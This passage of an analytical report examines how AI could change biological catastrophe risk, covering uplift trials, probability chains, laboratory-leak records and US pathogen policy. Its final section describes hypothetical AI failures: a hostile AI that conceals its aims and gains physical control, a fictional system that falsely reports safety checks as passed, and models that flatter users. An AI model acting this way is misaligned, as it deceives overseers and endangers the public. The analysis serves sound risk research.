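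To show how the method works, Walsh used data from an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. Each person answered five planning tasks in writing, and biosecurity experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, drew one at random for each task, multiplied the five together and repeated this 10,000 times.

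The average was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. He assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people in either case, so the expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

The increase from 0.005 to 0.017 is more than threefold, yet Walsh reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, and neither did RAND in a similar study. The increase is this large because the probabilities of the five steps are multiplied together. An improvement of only about 28 per cent per step, from roughly 0.35 to 0.44, is enough to produce it. If chance produced part of the difference at each step, the multiplication compounds that too.

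An accuracy score is also a poor substitute for a probability. A 10 meant that the answer included every key step, so a plan that scored 7 was missing at least one and might have had no chance of working. Walsh accepts that writing a plan and carrying it out are different abilities, and he calls the scenario notional. His numbers are best treated as an illustration of the arithmetic.

Much larger models have the same weakness. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism by combining probabilities and consequences for 28 biological agents. The National Academies noted in a review that the resulting numbers and rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of the model's many steps.

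### Why correlated steps break the multiplication

Multiplying averages is correct only if actors who succeed at one step are no more or less likely than others to succeed at the next. Suppose that half of all actors are skilled, with a 0.9 chance of success at every step, and the rest are unskilled, with a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is 0.5, so multiplying six averages gives the same 1.6 per cent as before. But a skilled actor completes the chain 53 per cent of the time and an unskilled one almost never does, so the true average is about 27 per cent, some 17 times higher.

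The correct rule is to multiply the chance of the first step by the conditional probability of the second, *given success at the first*, and so on. Anyone who gets through two steps is probably one of the skilled actors, so the later chances should be close to 0.9 instead of 0.5. Sandberg and Nelson avoid part of the problem by giving each actor in their model the same power at every step and multiplying separately for each level of power. Walsh draws a separate score for each step, which breaks any link between one person's answers.

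AI could add another correlation between the steps. If one system can help with every step and its safeguards fail once, they will probably fail again, making several steps easier. Paté-Cornell (2025) makes the general point in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an analyst has to assess the dependencies among events as well as the uncertainty about each one.

Dependence can also lower the risk. Walsh notes that a more severe disease may be harder for an attacker to cause, and that a severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public-health response. Probability and consequence then move in opposite directions, so raising one without lowering the other would overstate the danger.

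### How much does AI help a novice?

Estimating the probabilities in these chains requires evidence about uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do a task. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet without AI. Everyone attempted five biology tasks in a real laboratory, and three core tasks together made up the main test.

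Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the main test, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. Transformer also reports that participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

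Putting the 1.4 figure straight into a chain would be a mistake. Over three independent tasks, it would make completing all three 2.7 times as likely, but slightly fewer people in the AI group than in the comparison group completed the three core tasks. The upper end of the interval would imply an eighteenfold increase, which is impossible because 6.6 per cent of the comparison group succeeded, and eighteen times that is more than 100 per cent.

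AI models do much better when researchers test them directly rather than through a novice user. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions the non-profit SecureBio designed to test practical troubleshooting knowledge. A model that can answer these questions doesn't help a person who can't ask the right question or carry out the advice. Transformer reports that in exercises run by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by flattering them and leaving out detail.

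Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.2, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that the model was "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the third level of its safety scheme and said the model did not merit the fourth. The company also said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

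The companies were deciding how many safeguards to apply, and it can make sense to add them before anyone has proved that a model helps attackers. Both companies have since released more capable models. Neither those two system cards nor a trial of mid-2025 models can show how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

### From uplift to an annual probability

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to convert test results of this kind into a yearly risk. His report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, covers a single route to disaster: an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes on purpose. The model has six inputs:

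- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could do the technical work
- the share whom the police and other defences would fail to stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti compares today's baseline with a future in which AI makes another 10 per cent of science graduates capable of the technical work and also gives satisfactory help with planning. He asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) for their own estimates.

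| | Baseline | With the assumed AI abilities and no new safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti's annual probability | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers' annual probability | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Righetti's expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Expected deaths are a long-run average. In most years nobody would die this way, and in a rare year the toll could be in the millions.

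The table of inputs is more informative than the headline. Multiplying its rounded central values gives the number of attempts by capable people before the police or anyone else intervenes. People with doctorates in laboratory biology make about half of these attempts at baseline, but a tenth once AI helps. Science graduates' share rises from about a third to more than two-thirds. Sandberg and Nelson described this kind of reversal, in which a larger, less skilled group overtakes a smaller, more skilled one when the work gets easier.

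Righetti also assumes that when the work gets easier, the share of capable people without a biology doctorate who attempt it doubles. This assumption accounts for about half of the increase in attempts, and a laboratory trial can't test it. Very few people want to do this. His baseline estimate is that even among biology PhDs who could do the work, about 0.3 in a million try each year.

Montague would probably object to a different input, the chance of about 20 per cent that Righetti gives each attempt of growing into an epidemic. If the hard step reduced that chance to 0.02 per cent, the annual probability with AI would fall from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. Righetti has put the model online so that readers can change the inputs themselves, which is more useful than another central estimate.

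The trial by Hong and colleagues is directly relevant to Righetti's AI scenario, which requires a gain of 10 percentage points among science graduates. Novices with AI did 1.4 points worse than those without. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95 per cent interval from 9 points worse to 6 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the threshold, although the trial's novices are not the same group as Righetti's graduates.

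The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped Righetti run his survey, carried out a larger one in 2025. Its median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if an AI system matched a team of top virologists on SecureBio's test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that standard after 2030, but o3's results in spring 2025 suggest that it had already done so or come close.

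That doesn't make 1.5 per cent the right estimate for today. Respondents who imagined such a system in the 2030s may have pictured it alongside cheaper laboratory equipment or more automation. They may also have expected a high-scoring system to help novices more than the trial later found. Still, the experts were wrong by years about when AI would pass a test, which is a reason to put less confidence in their forecasts of what would follow.

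The increase is about sevenfold for Righetti, sixfold for his reviewers and fivefold for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The similarity of these figures is weaker support than it looks, because the field is small and the surveys share organisers. The forecasts also have no track record, because an event with a 1 per cent yearly chance will usually not happen for decades, even if the estimate is exactly right.

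### What 272 experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a broader question of many more people in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks for the next five years. The study defined a catastrophe by thresholds such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

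On current trends, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest expected severity and a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Weapons and cyberattacks were also among the five most severe risks and stayed above 10 per cent even with practical safeguards.

A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, twice Righetti's estimate of the risk with AI. The two estimates do not really conflict, because Saeri and colleagues' figure covers chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons and malware as well as biological weapons. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and caused no deaths would count. Nobody can extract a figure for biology from the total.

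The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Because of this overlap, the ratings alone don't determine the overall probability of a catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. If all 18 described the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 10 per cent.

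Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the percentages. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years, even after safeguards, which would be surprising from a well-calibrated panel.

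### Asking insurers to price a story

Surveys and chains both start from a list of things that could go wrong, and the list may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem in assessing AI risk. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who looks only at past losses ignores the last two groups.

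One proposed remedy is to combine scenario writing with insurance underwriting. A team writes detailed stories about catastrophes, and underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate a probability and a loss for each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the cycle repeats. The US government already does part of this for terrorism by requiring insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. For one of these, a car bomb in Atlanta, it specifies the street corner, the time and the wind.

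The underlying formula is a standard one in insurance. The total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If a catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average and costs $100 billion on average, the expected loss is $2 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible given the conjunction effect, since people who have spent weeks making a story vivid are poor judges of how likely it is. They also argue that the process can reduce excessive pessimism, because someone else estimates the probability of a frightening story. But underwriters normally rely on records of past claims, so they would also be guessing about an AI disaster with no precedent, though they may have more practice at making such estimates.

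### Do any of these methods estimate an interaction?

The studies quantify such different things that their percentages shouldn't appear side by side without an explanation.

| Work | What it puts a number on | Interaction between two failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg and Nelson | The likely power of the culprit, if an event happens | None |
| Walsh | Expected deaths in one scenario, with and without a chatbot | None |
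| Hong and colleagues | Novices' success at laboratory tasks, with and without AI | None |
| Righetti | Annual probability and deaths for one kind of attack | None, though attempts rise as the work gets easier |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Annual probability of a large human-caused epidemic, given an AI ability | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | Belief that each of 24 AI risks will be catastrophic within five years | None, since experts rated the risks one at a time |
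| Carpenter and colleagues | Total losses from catastrophes over time | None in the basic formula |

In most of this work, AI does what a malicious user wants rather than malfunctioning or escaping control, so the estimates are about one failure that AI makes more likely. Carpenter and colleagues' formula could include several disasters, but it treats their losses as independent. It therefore assumes that a second catastrophe causes the same average loss whether it happens a week or thirty years after the first, which rules out the proximity effect.

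Researchers who study global risks in general have estimated how one risk triggers another. *Evolution of threats in the global risk network* uses likelihoods that experts supplied for the World Economic Forum's annual risk reports. Each risk is either active or passive. In every time step, an active risk *j* can activate a passive neighbour *i* with probability

1 − e^(−λⱼᵢ)

where λⱼᵢ is the strength of the link. If λⱼᵢ is 0.1, the chance is 9.5 per cent per step. A risk can also start without help from another, so the model separates a cascade from a coincidence, as the 2075 model does not.

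The results are harder to accept. An earlier paper on the same network, *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, reports a million simulated runs for cascades that each began with a single risk. A water supply crisis was the least contagious of the five highly contagious starting risks it compares, yet the cascade it started had a more than 1 per cent chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or more than eight centuries. No society's links between risks stay the same for that long, so the figure is more a property of the model than a forecast. The model also treats each risk as either on or off, so it covers one risk triggering another but not a risk getting worse.

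A similar calculation for AI and biology would need only a few numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI failure has a 10 per cent chance in a given year, and that an outbreak has a 1 per cent chance if there is no such failure.

| Effect of the AI failure | Annual chance of an outbreak | Expected harm from outbreaks (no effect = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 100 |
| Makes an outbreak three times as likely | 1.2% | 120 |
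| Makes an outbreak four times as harmful | 1% | 130 |
| Both | 1.2% | 210 |

Tripling the chance of an outbreak adds only a fifth to the total, because the AI failure occurs in only one year in ten. Triggering and worsening together add far more than the sum of their separate effects, because the extra outbreaks are the ones that do the most harm. An analyst who estimated the two effects in separate studies and added the results would get 150 instead of 210.

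Walsh's paired scenarios could supply these inputs if the second row contained a specific AI failure, such as a forecasting tool that gives wrong numbers, instead of a helpful chatbot. Underwriters could then estimate the losses from the same outbreak with and without the failure. Ideally, a different team would work on each version, so that neither adjusted its answer to fit the other. The ratio of the two losses would still be a judgement, and a single team's habits could distort it, so several pairs of teams would be better than one.

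## How could AI change the risk of a laboratory leak?

Laboratory accidents are far more common than biological attacks, so an estimate of how AI changes the risk of a leak can start from records of past accidents. But those records are incomplete, and nobody appears to have compared accident rates in laboratories that use AI with rates in those that don't.

### What the accident record contains

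*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) covers two kinds of accident, found by searching journals, accident databases and online reports. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a worker or student catches through laboratory work. An escape is an unintended release of a pathogen from containment, whether or not anyone falls ill. The search found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, 12 of which went beyond the laboratory. The period covered starts in 2000, so the paper leaves out earlier disasters such as the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union.

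One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, and 109 of those cases came from a single outbreak among students and staff in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 per cent of all infections.

The number of leaks is a poor guide to the harm they do. In 2003 and 2004, the SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, with one known case each in Singapore and Taiwan and 11 in Beijing. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria after using expired disinfectant, infecting 10,528 people. That accident accounts for more than 99 per cent of the human cases that Blacksell and colleagues list for the escapes.

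The true numbers are almost certainly higher. Of the 309 infections, 238 happened in the United States, which probably reflects American reporting more than American laboratories. A later search, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), ran to 2024 and found 712 infections. Three extra years can hardly explain such a large increase. Asking laboratories directly also turns up more cases than reading what they publish. Blacksell and colleagues mention a 1951 survey of about 5,000 laboratories that identified 1,342 infections. They suspect that accidents have become less frequent since then, but they can't be sure without formal worldwide reporting.

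Under-reporting will make it hard to judge whether AI improves safety. Suppose laboratories have 100 infections a year and report one in ten. If AI monitoring cuts infections to 50 and reveals half of them, the reported total rises from 10 to 25, and laboratories look more dangerous even though infections have halved.

### Once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion?

The best-known estimates of escape risk come from a dispute over experiments that could make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported a pause in US funding for this work. They multiplied two numbers:

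- the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection, which they put at 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year (one laboratory operating for one year), based on four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years
- the chance that one infected worker starts a global spread, which they put at 5 to 60 per cent

The result is a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a single laboratory causes a pandemic in a given year. All four infections happened at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels.

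Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure seems to be a mistake. They assume that at least 24 per cent of 7 billion people would catch the virus and at least 1 per cent of those would die, which gives a minimum of about 17 million deaths.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who carries out such experiments, started from the same US data in his reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that the average laboratory is the wrong comparison for his own and adjusted the numbers step by step.

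| Input | Fouchier's value or adjustment | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infections per worker-year | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 | None of the recorded US infections involved a virus |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | Divide by 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | Multiply by 0.35 | Vaccine efficacy of about 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Multiply by 0.2 | Drug efficacy of about 80% |
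| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Earlier estimates |
| Treated staff shed less virus | Divide by 100 | His assumption, drawing on earlier studies |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | One contact at most, instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic strains | Divide by 2 | Experiments in ferrets |

For a laboratory with ten staff, he concluded that an infection with onward transmission would happen less than once in 33 billion years. At the pessimistic end of both ranges, his estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

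Very little of this gap comes from data. The last three adjustments reduce the risk by a factor of 20,000. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factors of 10 for safer facilities and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought that vaccines and drugs would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. If they are right and the rest of Fouchier's calculation stands, 33 billion years becomes about 2 million.

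The absence of viral infections is also weaker evidence of a low infection rate than it looks. When no infections occur in *n* laboratory-years, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.2 per cent Lipsitch and Inglesby started with. They point out that the observed rate already includes many workers who had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing it again for those protections counts the benefit twice.

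The most serious problem is that Fouchier's safeguards can all fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The recipients had no reason to take precautions. If 1 per cent of infections bypassed every safeguard in this way, the chance that an infection spreads would be at least 0.05 to 0.6 per cent, which is 200 times Fouchier's figure.

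Fouchier is surely right that a purpose-built laboratory with trained, vaccinated staff is safer than an average one. His critics accept that risk assessors should make some allowance for this, but nobody has measured how large it should be. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, called for basic research on laboratory safety after their firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed these experiments for the US government.

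Other published estimates use different units. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives Gryphon's estimate as a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in all US research of this kind. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure is also 0.1 per cent, but for one laboratory. The researcher Lynn Klotz estimates a 0.3 per cent chance per laboratory-year of any release into the community, though most such releases would not start a pandemic.

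### Twice the experiments at half the rate

The number of leaks to expect in a year is

experiments per year × leaks per experiment

If laboratories run 10,000 experiments a year and one in 100,000 causes a leak, they should expect 0.1 leaks a year, or one a decade. If AI doubles the number of experiments and halves the chance that each one causes a leak, the expected number stays the same. An AI developer could then truthfully claim to have made each experiment twice as safe, even though the risk to the public had not fallen.

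AI could affect either number, and the evidence for most of the possible effects is thin.

| Possible effect of AI | Leak risk | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hazardous experiments | Up | Conjecture |
| More laboratories | Up | The number is growing, but the link to AI is conjecture |
| Automation with fewer people watching | Up or down | Automated laboratories exist, but their effect on accidents is conjecture |
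| Unfamiliar organisms | Up | AI has helped to design some, but the effect on leaks is conjecture |
| Predictions that replace hazardous experiments | Down | Models can make some of these predictions, with an unknown effect on accidents |
| Better monitoring of equipment and stocks | Down | Conjecture, though past accidents suggest where it would help |
| Faster detection of infected staff | Down | Simulations of routine testing, without AI |

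AI can reduce the number of experiments per project, but it may not reduce the total. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that biological AI models can increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments with dangerous viruses. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how AI tools filter designs, leaving a "potentially manageable number" for laboratory testing. But this may also make projects feasible that nobody would otherwise have started. If AI cuts the tests per project from 100 to 20, total testing falls only if the number of projects grows less than fivefold.

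The effect on leak risk also depends on which experiments AI replaces. Suppose a laboratory runs 900 routine experiments a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak, and 100 hazardous ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Halving the routine work would reduce expected leaks by 4 per cent, while halving the hazardous work would reduce them by 46 per cent. The predictions that Hanke and colleagues describe would replace hazardous experiments, so even modest use of these predictions could help.

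AI could also create demand for hazardous experiments. The National Academies found that models of how viruses behave lack good training data, and that scientists still have to test designs physically. A developer who wants a better model therefore has a reason to pay for more measurements, some of which would involve dangerous viruses. It is unclear whether this has happened on any scale.

The number of maximum-containment laboratories is rising for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites a count of 38 from 2010 and 2011. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 51 by 2023, with three more under construction and 15 planned. If all 18 open and work at the same pace as the others,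 the leak rate per laboratory must fall by about a quarter to keep the expected number of leaks constant.

### Robots and fewer people at the bench

The effect of automation is the hardest to predict. Robots can't be infected, and moving people away from the bench would prevent many of the needle injuries and errors of technique in the accident record. But Hanke and colleagues describe how developers are connecting biological models to AI agents and automated laboratories, which then design, build and test in rapid cycles. These cycles leave little time to catch a mistake before the next step, an example of what Perrow calls tight coupling. A faulty instruction could affect hundreds of experiments before a person checked any of them.

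Many past accidents began away from the bench. The Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant. In 2014, staff who were moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus that were no longer in the institution's records. In 2007, damaged drains at Pirbright in England let foot-and-mouth virus reach nearby farms. A robot at the bench would not have prevented any of these accidents, but fairly simple software that tracked expiry dates, stocks and pipe inspections could plausibly have prevented all three.

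AI-designed organisms would pose a different problem, because the accident record covers only known pathogens. In 2025, the National Academies judged that AI tools could not design a self-replicating virus from scratch. A year later, Hanke and colleagues cited work in which AI models helped generate new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, and designing a human pathogen is much harder, but the National Academies' judgement already needs qualifying. If a new organism did escape, health officials might have no test for it and no past outbreak to compare it with.

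### Catching an infection early

The best numbers on reducing leak risk are about detection. Cohen and colleagues simulated what happens after one worker at a maximum-containment laboratory catches a virus resembling the original strain of COVID-19. They modeled 20 laboratory workers and 980 other people, and defined an outbreak as at least 50 infections within 100 days.

| Routine testing of staff | Chance of an outbreak, pessimistic assumptions | Chance of an outbreak, optimistic assumptions |
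| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 42% |
| Once a week | 30% | 20% |
| Twice a week | 24% | 16% |
| Five times a week | 19% | 12% |

The optimistic case assumes that tests are more sensitive and that infected staff go into isolation a day sooner. Weekly testing would then almost exactly cancel out a doubling of infections. High-containment laboratories don't normally test staff who have no symptoms, so starting to do so could reduce the risk without any AI.

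Cohen and colleagues assumed that tests never give false positives, but acknowledge that false positives would matter in practice. Testing 20 people weekly means 1,040 tests a year. If 1 per cent of these gave false positives, the laboratory would have about ten false alarms a year. One set of US data that Lipsitch and Inglesby use implies about one infection per 100 worker-years, or one every five years in a laboratory of this size, so there would be about 50 false alarms for each real infection. An AI system that watched for early signs of illness would have the same problem, and people might learn to ignore it, as they did with the BioWatch detectors.

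### What would make a leak "exponential"?

In the 2075 model's story, AI makes the leak of 2037 exponential, but Undheim and Ahmad name no mechanism. In the early stages of an outbreak, the number of new cases after time *t* is roughly

*N* × *R*^(*t*/*g*)

where *N* is the number of people infected at the start, *R* is the number each of them infects, and *g* is the time between one infection and the next. If *R* is above 1, growth is exponential with or without AI. To make a difference, an AI system would have to make the initial release larger, raise *R*, shorten *g* or lengthen the time before anyone responds. These are very different failures, and each calls for a different precaution.

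Another problem with the story is that the escaped material is a set of engineered compounds. A chemical that doesn't copy itself can't grow exponentially, however capable the AI. It can only accumulate as fast as something produces it. The sentence makes sense if an escaped organism makes the compounds, but then the organism's reproduction explains the exponential growth without any need for AI.

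A slower response is the easiest of the four mechanisms to study. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, each extra day between a positive test and isolation raised the odds of an outbreak by 15.5 per cent. An AI fault that added two days would therefore raise the odds by about a third. If the chance of an outbreak were 20 per cent, it would rise to 25 per cent, an interaction multiplier of about 1.25. This estimate relies on a simulated average for one kind of virus and one small community, but critics can check the mechanism behind it.

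Mirror organisms are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating them because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, which could let them spread through ecosystems. Mirror bacteria would resemble the contamination in the 2075 story more closely than any ordinary leak does. But the scientists identified the natural defences that might fail, and researchers can study parts of that argument without making the organism. The danger also doesn't depend on AI, which would matter only if it helped someone build a mirror organism sooner.

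### Rules on dangerous research

US rules on dangerous pathogen research have changed several times since the 2014 funding pause. A policy issued in 2024 combined two earlier sets of rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered its Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

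The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven such outcomes, including easier transmission and weaker protection from vaccines. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that all life sciences research will face stricter review and reporting requirements.

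Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. The new approach suits AI-designed organisms better, since a new organism wouldn't be on a list. If a federally funded scientist tried to make a dangerous organism designed by an AI model, the ban would presumably apply just as it would if a person had designed it.

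The new White House policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Instead, the White House science office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor AI and other computer-based research in biology. The 2024 policy had recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. Hanke and colleagues, who wrote shortly before the new policy appeared, found no legally binding requirements anywhere to reduce the misuse of biological AI models.

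If the only aim is to prevent leaks, it may be sensible to restrict experiments more tightly than computation, because a computer model can't infect anyone. A ban on funding certain experiments may encourage scientists to use predictions instead. But a prediction of what makes a virus more dangerous can be copied and misused, so this change would reduce the risk of accidents somewhat while adding a risk of deliberate harm. A funding ban alone also doesn't restrict privately funded laboratories.

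Other countries have similar gaps. In a 2025 statement, the British funding agency UK Research and Innovation listed AI among the technologies that could open pathogen research to misuse, but it relies largely on researchers and their institutions to govern themselves. African biosafety bodies inspect and certify physical laboratories, but their training and standards don't cover AI-assisted design, according to *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026). Trained inspectors are already scarce there, so adding AI to their duties without hiring more could leave them less time to check drains, disinfectants and stocks.

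## What would an unaligned AI add to a biological hazard?

Outbreaks and laboratory leaks happen without AI, so a scenario that adds an unaligned AI should explain what the AI changes. Many scenarios leave this vague, because "AI failure" covers very different events. An AI system might seek to cause harm, or it might make a mistake in a laboratory. It might also play no part in starting an outbreak but mislead the people trying to stop it.

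### Three kinds of AI failure

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests that it helps to separate these cases by asking whether the harm is intended, whether a person or an AI is acting, and whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want. The last question distinguishes a hostile AI, which is dangerous because it is competent, from a forecasting tool that is dangerous because it works badly.

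| Case | Causal chain | What would have to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile AI | A system acquires aims that conflict with people's, conceals them, gains control of physical resources, and causes an outbreak or obstructs the response. | The aims survive training and testing, the system can act in the physical world, and nobody stops it in time. |
| Laboratory error | A design tool or automated laboratory produces a wrong result, people or machines act on it, and work that looked safe turns out to be hazardous. | The error makes something more dangerous instead of useless, no check catches it, and containment then fails. |
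| Response failure | An outbreak starts for unrelated reasons, an AI tool gives wrong answers or stops working, and officials act too late. | Officials depend on the tool, have no independent source of information, and are slow to notice the fault. |

Chin's own profile of biological risk describes human misuse, in which a person who intends harm uses a capable model to cause it, so it fits none of these three cases. A developer that tests its models only for how much they help attackers could therefore miss all three.

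A laboratory error probably needs the most bad luck to cause harm. Most wrong designs presumably don't work, since breaking a biological function is easier than adding a dangerous one. The risk depends on how many errors go unchecked and on whether the laboratory handles hazardous material.

Misalignment without hostility can also cause such an error. *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), includes a fictional system called Agent-3 that is honest only about things its training process could verify. It favours whatever looks good to its overseers, but it isn't plotting against them. If a system like this ran a laboratory, it might report that a safety check had succeeded when it hadn't. Catching this would require an inspector who doesn't rely on the system's reports, whereas better data could improve a tool that is merely inaccurate.

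AI could reduce the average number of response failures but make the worst case much worse. In a hypothetical example, 50 regional health agencies each have their own forecaster, who misjudges one outbreak in ten, independently of the others. On average, five agencies get an outbreak wrong, and they can compare their forecasts with those of the other 45. Suppose all 50 then switch to the same AI tool, which is wrong about only one outbreak in fifty. The average number of mistaken agencies falls from five to one. But when the tool is wrong, all 50 agencies are wrong together, and they can't discover the mistake by comparing forecasts.

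An AI failure can also hamper an outbreak response without involving any health software. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, RAND imagined an AI that controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. The exercise includes no pandemic, but hospitals would struggle to treat patients in an outbreak without electricity or clean water. According to RAND's 2025 report, participants prioritized tougher infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Backup power and a written plan would help whether the AI was hostile or malfunctioning.

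### RAND's study of extinction

The hostile case has received the most attention. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND paper, examines its most extreme version. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat".

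The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analysed how an AI might exploit three threats often called existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether the AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as success. Vermeer describes the researchers reasoning through the physical limits of each threat, though The Sociable, a technology news site, calls the work war-gaming.

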